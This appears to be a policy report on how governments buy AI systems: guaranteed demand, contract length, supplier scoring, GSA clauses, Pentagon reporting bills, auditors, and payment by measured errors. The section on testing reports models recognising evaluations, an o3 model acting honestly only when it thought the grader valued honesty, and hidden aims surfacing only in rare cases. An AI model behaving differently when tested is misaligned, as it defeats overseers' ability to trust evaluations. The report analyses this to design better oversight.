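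The government dropped Anthropic even though government users admired its product, and kept adding xAI's product after it had twice embarrassed the company. Two cases can't establish a rule, and politics affected both, but they suggest that a supplier's federal sales depend on its relations with senior officials at least as much as on its record of failures. Sales that depend on such relations are poorly guaranteed, and they give the supplier little feedback about failures. A firm in this position would benefit from spending its effort on the officials, as Kornai's factory managers did.

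### Longer contracts in the states

State governments seem to give their AI suppliers longer contracts. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, examined a dataset of more than 600 state contracts collected by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. The average contract ran for seven years, and language models from seven years ago would now be useless for most office work. Some contracts ran for a decade or more.

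More than four in five of these contracts came through a cooperative purchasing scheme, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. These agreements usually leave each state free to decide whether to buy, so a seven-year term doesn't guarantee seven years of sales. They also spread mistakes, because if the first state forgets to ask for error rates, the others may copy a contract that doesn't require them.

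Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions. Provisions on transparency, such as audit rights and duties to report, made up 5.3%, and those on fairness and accountability made up 2.4%.

These percentages may be less bad than they sound, because any contract needs many routine clauses. The 5.3% is about 200 provisions, or nearly one per contract, and a single well-written right to audit could be enough. But if some contracts contain several of these provisions, many others have none. The 90 or so provisions on fairness and accountability would cover fewer than half of the contracts even if each were in a different one.

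Kim and Kesari also argue that after an AI system fails, agencies often sign a longer contract, because they turn to an established supplier that seems safer. Their example is Michigan's unemployment agency, which in 2013 hired Fast Enterprises to build a system called MiDAS. Over the next two years the system wrongly accused at least 34,000 people of fraud, and 93% of its accusations were false. In 2022 the state replaced it with a system from Deloitte under a ten-year contract worth about $78 million. Kim and Kesari found that neither contract meaningfully required independent performance audits.

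Michigan did replace the failed product, so its demand for it was not unconditional. But the replacement came seven years after the false accusations ended, and the next supplier got a ten-year contract. One example can't show how often agencies respond this way, and the memo gives no count. An agency that has just suffered a failure might reasonably want a supplier with a longer record, but it would be more reasonable to ask that supplier for a shorter contract.

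### Britain's promise to buy chips

Some governments openly promise purchases to help domestic industry. In November 2025 the British government announced an advance market commitment of up to £100 million for AI hardware from British companies. It said it would be the first customer for chips that met an agreed performance standard. A start-up can use such a promise to seek investment before it has sold anything.

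This resembles the promised production orders that led American contractors to spend more of their own money on research, because the company still has to earn the order. But the promise is for "up to" £100 million, which is another maximum. It also relies on a performance standard, which works better for a chip, whose speed and power use engineers can measure in a laboratory, than for a system that summarises asylum interviews. China's data-rich police contracts instead supported domestic AI firms by giving them training data.

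### What an unrepaired fault costs the supplier

A guarantee matters more when it covers more of a supplier's income. The following formula gives a rough estimate of what a supplier loses by not fixing a fault.

*income lost per year = the sum, over all customer groups, of (annual revenue from the group × share of that revenue that would leave because of the fault)*

A guarantee sets the second term to zero for the government. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report. If the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million ceiling of its 2025 contract in one year, far more than it committed at the start, it would supply 0.4% of that revenue.

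Palantir is a much better example of a supplier that depends on government. It reported revenue of about $4.5 billion for 2025, of which about $2.4 billion, or 54%, came from government customers in the United States and elsewhere. The table assumes that a fault would cost a supplier 1% of its revenue from customers who are free to leave.

| | OpenAI | Palantir |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $4.5 billion |
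| Government revenue in this example | $0.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Loss if all customers can leave | $500 million | $45 million |
| Loss if government revenue is guaranteed | $498 million | $21 million |
| Reduction due to the guarantee | 0.4% | 54% |

The guarantee makes almost no difference for OpenAI. If the repair cost $30 million, OpenAI would make it whether or not its government customers could leave, but Palantir would make it only if its own government customers could leave.

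Palantir's government sales are not guaranteed, and its private business has been growing quickly, so it depends less on government each year. It also buys the language models it uses from AI developers, and it acted as a powerful customer when it moved Maven from Claude to other models. A developer that wants to stay on Palantir's platform has to keep it satisfied. Smaller firms may depend on government far more. Denford and colleagues found that 87% of the companies in their count had only one or two federal AI contracts, and one contract can provide most of a start-up's income for the year.

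The result for OpenAI changes if the fault affects only the government. Suppose ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, mishandles a military date format that private customers never use. If the Pentagon were free to leave and would respond by halving its $200 million of spending, OpenAI would lose $100 million a year, easily enough to justify a $5 million repair. If the Pentagon were certain to stay, OpenAI would lose nothing by leaving the fault in place. The government's small share of OpenAI's total revenue wouldn't change this, because no other customer would have a reason to object.

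Even if its purchases were not guaranteed, the Pentagon might wait a long time for a fix. If the same engineers could instead work on a fault that threatens $498 million of private revenue, a sensible manager would send them there first. A government agency that gets slow service from a large AI developer may be too small a customer to get priority, in which case a shorter contract would not help.

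The formula counts only customers who leave because of the fault, so it gives zero for any fault that nobody notices, such as hidden cheating. It also leaves out reputation. Investors valued research contracts at many times the revenue from those contracts because they expected later orders. A developer may value a Pentagon contract for similar reasons, or because other customers take it as a sign of quality. Such a developer has more to lose from a visible failure than its government revenue alone.

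### When private customers find faults for the government

The best reason to doubt that guaranteed demand hides failures in general-purpose AI is that governments mostly buy models that millions of other people also use. If a new version of ChatGPT starts inventing citations, students and lawyers will complain within days, OpenAI will look for the cause, and the Defense Department will eventually get the repaired model even if none of its own staff reported the problem. Prison-made helmets and the Post Office's accounting system had no comparable group of private users.

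This spillover of feedback works best when the government uses the same model and version as the public, for similar tasks. GenAI.mil meets most of these conditions only in part. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes products adapted to military needs. The underlying models may be close to the public ones, but the instructions, filters or extra training a developer adds for one customer can introduce a fault. The public cannot find such a fault because it never uses that version.

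Government and private users can also be on different versions of a model at the same time. The military has to approve software for each level of security, and the Pentagon said that some features of ChatGPT Mil would arrive later than the main ones. Suppose a model's March version has a new bug, which private users expose in April and the developer fixes in May. An agency that adopted the March version and has to approve each update separately might still be using it in September. By then private users would have stopped complaining about the bug, and the developer's engineers may have forgotten it.

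An official quoted by Vincent pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the platform available there, did not allow users to build agents or connect the models to their inboxes. Those limits prevent some failures, since a model that can't reach an inbox can't delete anything in it. They also mean that the Pentagon can learn little from the faults private users find in agents about how its own, more restricted tools fail.

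Many of the mistakes an analyst sees in Maven could also come from the software around the model, such as Palantir's prompts, or from the military's old records. No private user of ChatGPT or Grok would encounter those mistakes. The military also asks questions that nobody else does. A model might be excellent at legal research but unreliable at estimating what a building is used for from ten-year-old reports, and no amount of private use would reveal the weakness.

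Companies whose only customers are governments get no spillover at all, unless they build their products on models that the public also uses.

### Rescuing AI companies

A government's promise to buy AI is separate from the question of whether it would rescue a large developer that could not pay its debts. Debate over such a rescue became public in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. She soon withdrew the word and said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the United States had at least five major developers of leading models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

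The argument for rescuing a large AI developer is that its failure could harm others. AI developers have promised enormous sums to chipmakers and data centre companies, some of which have borrowed against those promises. One large failure could spread to the lenders and to rival developers. Hospitals and government offices that had built their work around a model might lose it at short notice. A few weeks before the controversy, Altman said that when something becomes big enough, the government ends up as its insurer of last resort. He was predicting this rather than asking for it, but budget constraints soften because companies expect to be rescued.

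The argument against a rescue is partly Sacks's and partly Kornai's point about careless managers. Lenders who expect a rescue will finance projects they would otherwise refuse, and healthy competitors would have to compete with a firm the government had saved from its own mistakes. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude lends Sacks some support, since even a model built into targeting software proved replaceable within months. But the Pentagon had time to plan, Anthropic was still in business, and three rivals were eager for the work. An agency might find it much harder to replace a supplier that collapsed during a general crisis.

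If a government denies in advance that its demand is guaranteed, suppliers may not believe it, just as the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model could not convince applicants that it would stop funding slow projects.

For a company like OpenAI, the expectation of a rescue could matter much more than any purchase guarantee. The fault in the earlier example would cost it $500 million a year if all its customers could leave, and the Pentagon's guarantee reduced that by $2 million. If its managers instead saw a 10% chance that the government would eventually make up whatever the company lost, the expected loss would fall by $50 million, 25 times as much, because a rescue also covers revenue lost from private customers. This probably overstates the effect. Governments seldom repay every lost dollar, and the owners and managers of a rescued company often lose their shares or jobs, so they would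 still have good reason to keep their customers.

Altman also wrote that governments might build and own a national reserve of computing power, which could involve buying a great deal of it. The benefits, he said, should then go to the government and not to private companies. This would be an ordinary purchase as long as the government needed the computing power and could refuse data centres that did not work. If it bought mainly to keep their builders solvent, the purchase would be closer to a rescue, and the government would have little reason to refuse them.

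## What can restore feedback when demand is guaranteed?

A government can promise to buy a product and still refuse to pay for one that does not work. American chipmakers in the 1960s and some vaccine makers since then had unusually secure demand, but their customers tested what they bought. Buyers of AI systems can copy part of that arrangement, and they can also score their suppliers, require reports from them or change how they pay.

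### Promises that came with tests

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold, according to John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors on one piece of silicon. Chips cost $50 on average, which was too expensive for private customers.

The Air Force's Minuteman missile and NASA's Apollo spacecraft soon became the main users. A Minuteman stood in its silo for months with its guidance computer running. If the computer had 2,000 chips and each failed once in 100 years on average, one would fail about every 18 days. The Air Force therefore made reliability a condition of sale. As Paul Ceruzzi describes in *A History of Modern Computing* (1998), suppliers had to document how they made their parts, test them heavily and trace the causes of failures.

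The MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo computer built its logic from a single type of chip, so its engineers could collect data on one part instead of dozens. Eldon Hall, who led the design, explained in *Reliability History of the Apollo Guidance Computer* (1972) that the laboratory put each batch through heat, mechanical stress and electrical checks. Engineers examined the chips that failed, and the laboratory could reject the whole batch.

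According to Tilton, the average price of a chip had fallen to $2.33 by 1968, and the government's share of the market to 37%. Manufacturers would probably have cut their costs as they gained experience even without government demand, but having a large and secure customer clearly did not stop them from improving. Only suppliers whose chips passed could count on the sales, and a supplier whose batch failed could learn why.

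Vaccine buyers have made the same kind of promise in writing. In an advance market commitment, donors agree to subsidise a product that does not exist yet or is in short supply. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviewed a $1.5 billion commitment to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that kills many young children. Manufacturers received about $7 a dose at first and agreed to supply later doses for no more than $3.50.

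A vaccine qualified only if it met a standard donors had set in advance, including which strains it had to cover. Poor countries also had to ask for it, so a vaccine that met the standard but nobody wanted would have earned nothing. Kremer and colleagues report that manufacturers developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Two of the vaccines were nearly finished when the programme began, so the promise probably did more to expand production than to speed up invention.

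During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government used several payment rules at once. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and the companies had delivered it. It paid some other developers in advance for research and manufacturing, because waiting for results would have added months of delay. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it meant paying for vaccines that might fail.

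The government also paid the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions to reserve factory space in Baltimore. In early 2021, ingredients of one vaccine contaminated a batch of another there. Two House committees concluded in *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) that quality failures led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. Regulators and quality checks kept the contaminated batch from patients. But the government paid Emergent's reservation fees for having a factory available, whereas it would have paid Pfizer nothing for doses that regulators rejected.

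### How far AI systems can meet the same condition

With both the chips and the vaccines, the buyer could test quality before paying. The supplier had little control over the tests, whereas factory staff chose the samples for the inspection of the prison-made helmets. The product that passed the test was also the same one that people later used.

AI systems meet these conditions only in part. An agency can test a summarising tool on 500 old files before signing a contract and count its mistakes. But the supplier may replace the underlying model three months later, whereas an Apollo chip did not change after it had passed, and the agency can infer little about the new model from the old test results.

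A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better during it, but the o3 model that kept its promises only when it believed its grader valued honesty shows how recognition could lead to better behaviour.

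Car buyers have had a similar problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the standard emissions test and ran cleanly only during the test. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

The equivalent for AI is to check a random sample of the system's real work after it has finished. The model cannot behave better on the files that will be inspected, because nobody has chosen them yet. The hypothetical benefits office produces 52,000 summaries a year, with an error in one in 50. If it compared 1,000 of them with the full files, it would find 20 errors on average, and usually between 11 and 29. At 15 minutes a file and $40 an hour, the checks would cost $10,000 a year. The contract manager, who now sees about 50 tickets, would learn that the true number of errors is probably close to 1,000.

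Random checks are much less useful for rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, an inspector has to check roughly

*number of cases = 3 ÷ share of cases with the fault*

To have a good chance of catching a fault that occurs in one summary in 50, the office would have to check 150 files. For a fault in one in 10,000, it would have to check 30,000, more than half of its annual work. An AI's hidden aims may appear only in unusual situations, so finding them still requires specially designed tests. Some government work also has no known answer to check against. For example, an analyst who uses AI to estimate what a building is for may not find out for years whether the AI was right.

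A government that wants to use AI under a long commitment therefore needs to keep running acceptance tests for as long as the commitment lasts. It can still guarantee the supplier a customer, provided that the results affect something the supplier cares about.

### Scoring the supplier

*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) examines what happened when an Italian utility began scoring the contractors that worked on its network. The utility had previously awarded contracts on price alone. Its inspectors then started checking the contractors' work against 136 safety and quality requirements. The utility later announced that the scores would count in future awards, and finally switched to auctions that combined price and score.

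Suppose, for example, that a bid can earn up to 80 points for price and 20 for past performance. A contractor that met 90% of its earlier requirements gets 18 points for past performance, while one that met 30% gets six. The second contractor has to make up the 12-point difference by lowering its price, which may cost it more than doing the earlier work properly would have.

Decarolis and colleagues found that compliance rose from about 25% to more than 80%, with improvements among both good and bad contractors and across nearly all the requirements. Prices did not rise overall. It seems that contractors already knew how to meet the requirements but had no reason to do so.

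This is strong evidence that measurement with consequences can change behaviour quickly, though it comes from a single company. The result also depended on two conditions that an AI buyer may not have. The utility's inspectors could see whether a trench had a safety barrier, while most officials cannot tell whether a summary is accurate. The utility also had other contractors to choose from, and a bad score matters little to a supplier that will win the next contract anyway.

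The US government already scores its contractors in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System. Officials rate quality, timeliness and other aspects of a contract on a five-step scale from "exceptional" to "unsatisfactory", and other agencies can consult the ratings when choosing suppliers. In principle, this should work like the utility's scheme.

In practice, the ratings tend to be generous. An official who gives a low rating has to justify it in writing and may have to answer the contractor's objections, which a "satisfactory" rating avoids. The official may also need the contractor's cooperation for two more years. The Defense Department's inspector general, in *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017), found that officials often filed ratings late or did not explain them well enough. If nearly every supplier is rated satisfactory, the ratings do little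 to help the next buyer choose between them.

In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed replacing the Defense Department's rating scale with a record of specific failures, such as missed deliveries. This would probably reduce rating inflation, because an official can report a late delivery without making a difficult judgment. It would do less for AI systems, because a tool whose mistakes nobody had counted would have a clean record, and a supplier would look worse if its customer checked carefully.

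### What the White House requires of agencies

Three memoranda from the White House budget office set most of the federal rules on AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets the safeguards for high-impact uses, which VA had to apply to its AI scribe. Agencies must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

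The safeguards include the closest thing to a federal duty to collect feedback, but they did not apply to VA's chat tools because the department did not classify those tools as high-impact. A supplier would prefer that the safeguards not apply to its product either, and can help the agency describe the product as merely an aid to human judgment.

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing a system, and to avoid dependence on one vendor by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. It also encourages contracts that specify results. If an agency follows this advice, a failure can affect payment. But the agency has to choose the measure and the target, and the supplier usually knows better which targets are easy to meet.

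The third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, requires a channel for reporting untruthful or biased answers to the vendor. Of the three, it comes closest to giving the developer the reports it lacks. It also tells agencies to make compliance with the principles material to payment, so a vendor that falsely claimed to comply could face a fraud case. But a vendor could satisfy the reporting rule with a button three menus deep, then cite the lack of reports as evidence of quality.

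### The purchasing agency's AI clause

GSA has turned some of these ideas into a standard contract clause. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with several changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, so it applies while the agency works on a permanent rule.

The clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a large language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. A contractor that materially violates the clause must tell the government within 72 hours.

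*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the provisions that matter most for feedback. The government may run automated tests of a model for truthfulness, safety and bias, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model less truthful, weakens its safeguards or lowers its performance. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

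That last provision could make it easier for a captive buyer to leave. Under the renewal rule, the benefits office tolerated a gap of 500 errors a year when switching cost $150,000. Suppose the office had placed a $400,000 order and could recover the maximum of $100,000. Its switching cost would fall to $50,000, and the gap it tolerated would fall to about 167 errors a year. But removing an old system is only part of the cost of replacing it, and the agency would first have to show that the supplier was at fault.

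It may be difficult to show that a supplier is at fault. The June draft said a model "must be truthful". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no current model can guarantee this. GSA accepted the point and changed the requirement to "reasonable efforts". The new wording is more realistic, but a supplier whose tool gets one summary in 50 wrong could say it had made reasonable efforts.

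A larger gap in the seven-day rule is that it covers only changes that make a model worse, so it would not apply to a tool that has made the same mistakes since the agency bought it. A supplier can also avoid having anything to report by not measuring how an update affects accuracy. Many contractors could not measure this even if they tried. The Coalition pointed out that a firm reselling someone else's model often learns of changes only when the developer publishes release notes.

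The government's own tests are more promising. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the drafts did not require the government to disclose its test questions or methods. Secrecy keeps a supplier from training its model on the answers, but it also makes the results less useful for repairs, because an engineer who learns only that a model scored 71% does not know what to fix. Under the March draft, the government "may" share its results with the contractor but does not have to.

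### Who may use the feedback

The drafts of the clause contained two provisions with opposite effects on feedback. GSA's March version would have required contractors to set up channels through which officials could report problems without classifying them as incidents. A doctor who noticed a wrong medicine in an AI-written note could have reported it without deciding whether the error was a security breach or a sign of bias.

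But the March and June drafts also barred a supplier from improving its systems with any such report that included confidential government data, except to perform the same contract. The Coalition argued that a company that discovered a defect through government use would be unable to fix it in its commercial product, which would make the product worse for everyone, including the government.

The drafts would have let suppliers use a report that contained no government data. But useful reports usually include the faulty answer, and the drafts counted a model's answers as government data. A supplier could have fixed the tool for the office that complained and left the same fault in the version that 20 other agencies used. The Coalition proposed letting suppliers use combined feedback with identifying details removed, unless a customer objected. That would preserve much of the feedback's value,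 though removing those details from a classified report may leave nothing to learn from.

The June draft also required automated controls to keep a supplier's staff from seeing government data during normal operations. The Coalition asked whether this would prohibit people from reviewing answers for safety or accuracy. According to Will, the final clause gives technical support and maintenance providers access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. That could plausibly cover an engineer investigating a reported fault, but it might not cover one looking through ordinary answers for unreported faults.

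Other objections concerned who should be responsible for a model's behaviour. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which builds its platform on other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another firm's model. Nvidia worried that the rules would bind the publisher of a free model even when that publisher never sees any government data.

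Both companies had commercial reasons to object, but they identified a real problem. The firm with the contract hears about the fault, but another firm has to fix it. GSA responded by keeping the main contractor responsible and extending the clause to subcontractors that handle government data. That gives the contractor a reason to press the developer, although a small reseller has little power over a company the size of OpenAI.

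Civil liberties groups objected to political uses of the clause. EFF, the digital rights organisation, criticised the March draft for barring AI systems from refusing requests because of a company's own policies, which it thought would make the tools less safe. By October the critics were happier. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of EFF said people could understand that term very differently. If suppliers believe that officials will use the tests to punish political opinions, they will focus on pleasing the officials, who will then learn less from the tests about accuracy.

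### Reports to the Pentagon

The Defense Department may get a reporting rule of its own. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

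These companies would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue was material. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

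The bill would help with some of the failures that customers are least likely to notice. A developer that caught its model deceiving testers in the laboratory would have to tell the Pentagon, even if no soldier had complained. The bill mostly doesn't cover ordinary unreliability. For example, a wrong map reference in one report out of 200 would not be a security incident and would not clearly count as worrying behaviour.

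How the regulations define the threshold could matter too. If they counted only committed money, they might cover few suppliers, since the committed sum can be a small part of the ceiling, as it was at the start of OpenAI's Pentagon contract. If they counted ceilings, a supplier could prefer two contracts of $90 million to one of $180 million to stay below the threshold. The seven-day limit also starts only when a company discovers that an issue is material, so a company could take a long time to reach that conclusion.

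Vincent describes no change in payment after a report. That may be sensible, since harsh penalties can lead suppliers to hide problems, as bank managers did in Aghion, Bolton and Fries's work. But if a report never affects renewal, the supplier has little reason to fix the problem.

An earlier bill would have made the connection easier. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Gillibrand introduced in June, would send each report to the contracting officer as well as to the department's technical and security offices, so the official who decides on the next order would at least see it. The bill also calls for realistic testing before the military deploys AI in especially dangerous roles, and for monitoring afterwards. By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed voluntary guidance on insider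 threats and would not have required suppliers to report anything.

### Outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to set up internal safety teams (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 3). The commitment is voluntary. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so they must choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors will check.

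An auditor with good access could examine things customers never see, such as unfinished models, test results and how a company handles complaints. It could ask why reports from an agency had stopped, or whether engineers had repaired the faults on last year's list. But an audit of internal controls checks whether a company has a process for finding faults, and may not measure how many faults the product has.

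The larger concern is that companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

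The researchers changed the audit rules for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

Smoke is easier to measure than a model's honesty, so AI auditors might make more mistakes even with good incentives. But the Gujarat rules would be easy to copy. The government could assign auditors to AI companies, pay them from a fund that every company pays into, and have its own testers repeat a few evaluations. Companies would lose some commercial secrecy, since they could not refuse an auditor they disliked.

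The table compares the federal measures as they would apply to a supplier with secure sales. The last column is a judgment about incentives and does not describe anything suppliers have done.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Who would learn of it | Effect on payment | How a supplier could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Faults in high-impact uses | The agency | Use must stop if safeguards are missing | Help the agency to classify the use as low-risk |
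| M-25-22 | Whatever the contract measures | The agency and the supplier | Depends on the contract | Negotiate easy targets |
| M-26-04 | Answers that users think untruthful or biased | The supplier | Compliance can be a condition of payment | Make reporting difficult |
| GSA clause | Test results and harmful changes | Mainly the government | Suspension, or up to 25% of an order after termination for cause | Avoid measuring the effects of updates |
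| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Security incidents and worrying behaviour | The Pentagon | None described | Delay deciding that an issue is material |
| Outside auditors | Weak internal controls | The company, and possibly the government | None directly | Choose a lenient auditor |

Most of these measures send information from the supplier to the government, which helps a buyer that does not know what it is buying. The reports missing from the VA hospitals and the asylum offices have to go from the government to the supplier, and only the M-26-04 channel is clearly designed for that.

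### Keeping a second supplier

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engines sometimes stalled in flight, and Air Force officials thought the company was slow to fix them. Robert Drewes's *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (1987) describes how the Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative. In 1984 the Air Force gave General Electric about three quarters of the next year's order. Pratt & Whitney offered a more durable engine and better warranties, and the two companies competed for later orders.

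The Air Force still had to buy fighter engines from someone, so total demand was as secure as before, but neither company could be sure of its share. This is probably the most useful lesson for AI, because a government can commit to buying a service for ten years without committing to one supplier.

The drawback is the cost. The Air Force had to pay to develop a second engine and then maintain two sets of parts and skills. A second language model is much cheaper because several developers already sell them, but an agency still has to pay for another licence, security approval and training.

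A second supplier also gives the agency a new way to find errors. The benefits office could have two tools summarise the same files and ask a caseworker to check only the files where the summaries disagreed. If each tool made an error in 2% of the files, independently of the other, the caseworker would find nearly all the errors by checking about 4% of the files.

But language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Comparing two models would miss these shared errors. An agency should choose models from different developers and keep checking some of the files on which the models agree.

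Competition between two suppliers could favour speed over accuracy, as with the choice of models on GenAI.mil. To prevent this, the office would have to show staff the measured error rates next to the two buttons.

### Short terms and a right to leave

A short contract makes the supplier earn its renewal more often. The US government can already end most contracts when it likes, so it rarely lacks the legal right to leave. But a buyer that depends heavily on a model and has no replacement ready cannot credibly threaten to leave next month. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had become very dependent on Claude, and that if Anthropic had withdrawn the model, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

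The right to leave a supplier is most useful when the agency prepares for it. Both GSA drafts required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats. The Coalition wanted suppliers to be able to charge for unusual export work, which seems fair, but a supplier could set the price too high. An agency could agree on the price before signing and practise the move once a year with a small part of its work.

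Very short contract terms discourage repairs that take longer to pay off. Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 in profit a year from a contract, and a repair costing $60,000 would raise its chance of renewal from 60% to 90%. If the renewal is for one year, the repair is worth $30,000 to the supplier, so the supplier will not make it. If the renewal is for three years, the repair is worth $90,000, so the supplier will. Dewatripont and Maskin's argument for patient lenders rests on the same reasoning.

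A longer contract with an early exit avoids some of this conflict. The agency could promise three years but keep the right to leave without penalty if the measured error rate stayed above 2% for two quarters in a row. The supplier would have time to make slow repairs and a reason to make them. It could still game the measurements by doing its best work just before each one, so the agency should choose the files it measures at random from the whole quarter.

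### Paying by measured errors

An agency that really cannot leave a vendor can still pay it less when its tool makes errors. Suppose the benefits office pays $400,000 a year for its tool and deducts $100 for each estimated error. It checks 1,000 summaries, finds 20 errors and estimates about 1,040 for the whole year, so it deducts $104,000.

If the supplier halved the error rate, it would keep $52,000 more each year. It would therefore make a $40,000 repair even if renewal were certain. The office guarantees the quantity it will buy, but the price depends on quality, so the supplier loses money on each fault just as it would if customers were leaving.

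Even if the true error rate stayed the same, the number of errors in a sample of 1,000 files would vary by chance, usually between 11 and 29, so the deduction could range from about $57,000 to $151,000. A supplier would ask for a higher basic fee to cover that risk. Checking 4,000 files instead would halve the range but raise the cost of the checks from $10,000 to $40,000.

Such a contract also gives the supplier a reason to reduce the error count without improving the summaries, most easily by writing less. A summary that says a claimant "left" his job contains no false statement, but it omits whether he resigned or lost it, which decides whether he gets any money. ShotSpotter's New York contract had a similar weakness, because it set targets mainly for missed shootings rather than false alerts. The benefits office would have to count important omissions as errors, which takes more judgment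 than counting false statements.

Checkers have to use judgment, which leads to disputes. Each error they find in the sample represents 52 over the whole year and saves the office $5,200, so the supplier will suspect the checkers of being too strict. A checker chosen by neither side and paid a fixed fee, as in Gujarat, would reduce that suspicion. State AI contracts rarely include even a right to audit, so few governments have the contract terms they would need for any of this.

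Deductions could also discourage a supplier from admitting faults that the sample had missed. US aviation has dealt with this problem by rewarding disclosure. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The benefits office could waive the deduction if the supplier reported a fault before the checkers found it and repaired it within 30 days. A supplier might then hold back known faults and disclose them only when a check was due. The waiver should therefore apply only to faults reported soon after the supplier discovered them, and the supplier's internal records should be open to inspection.
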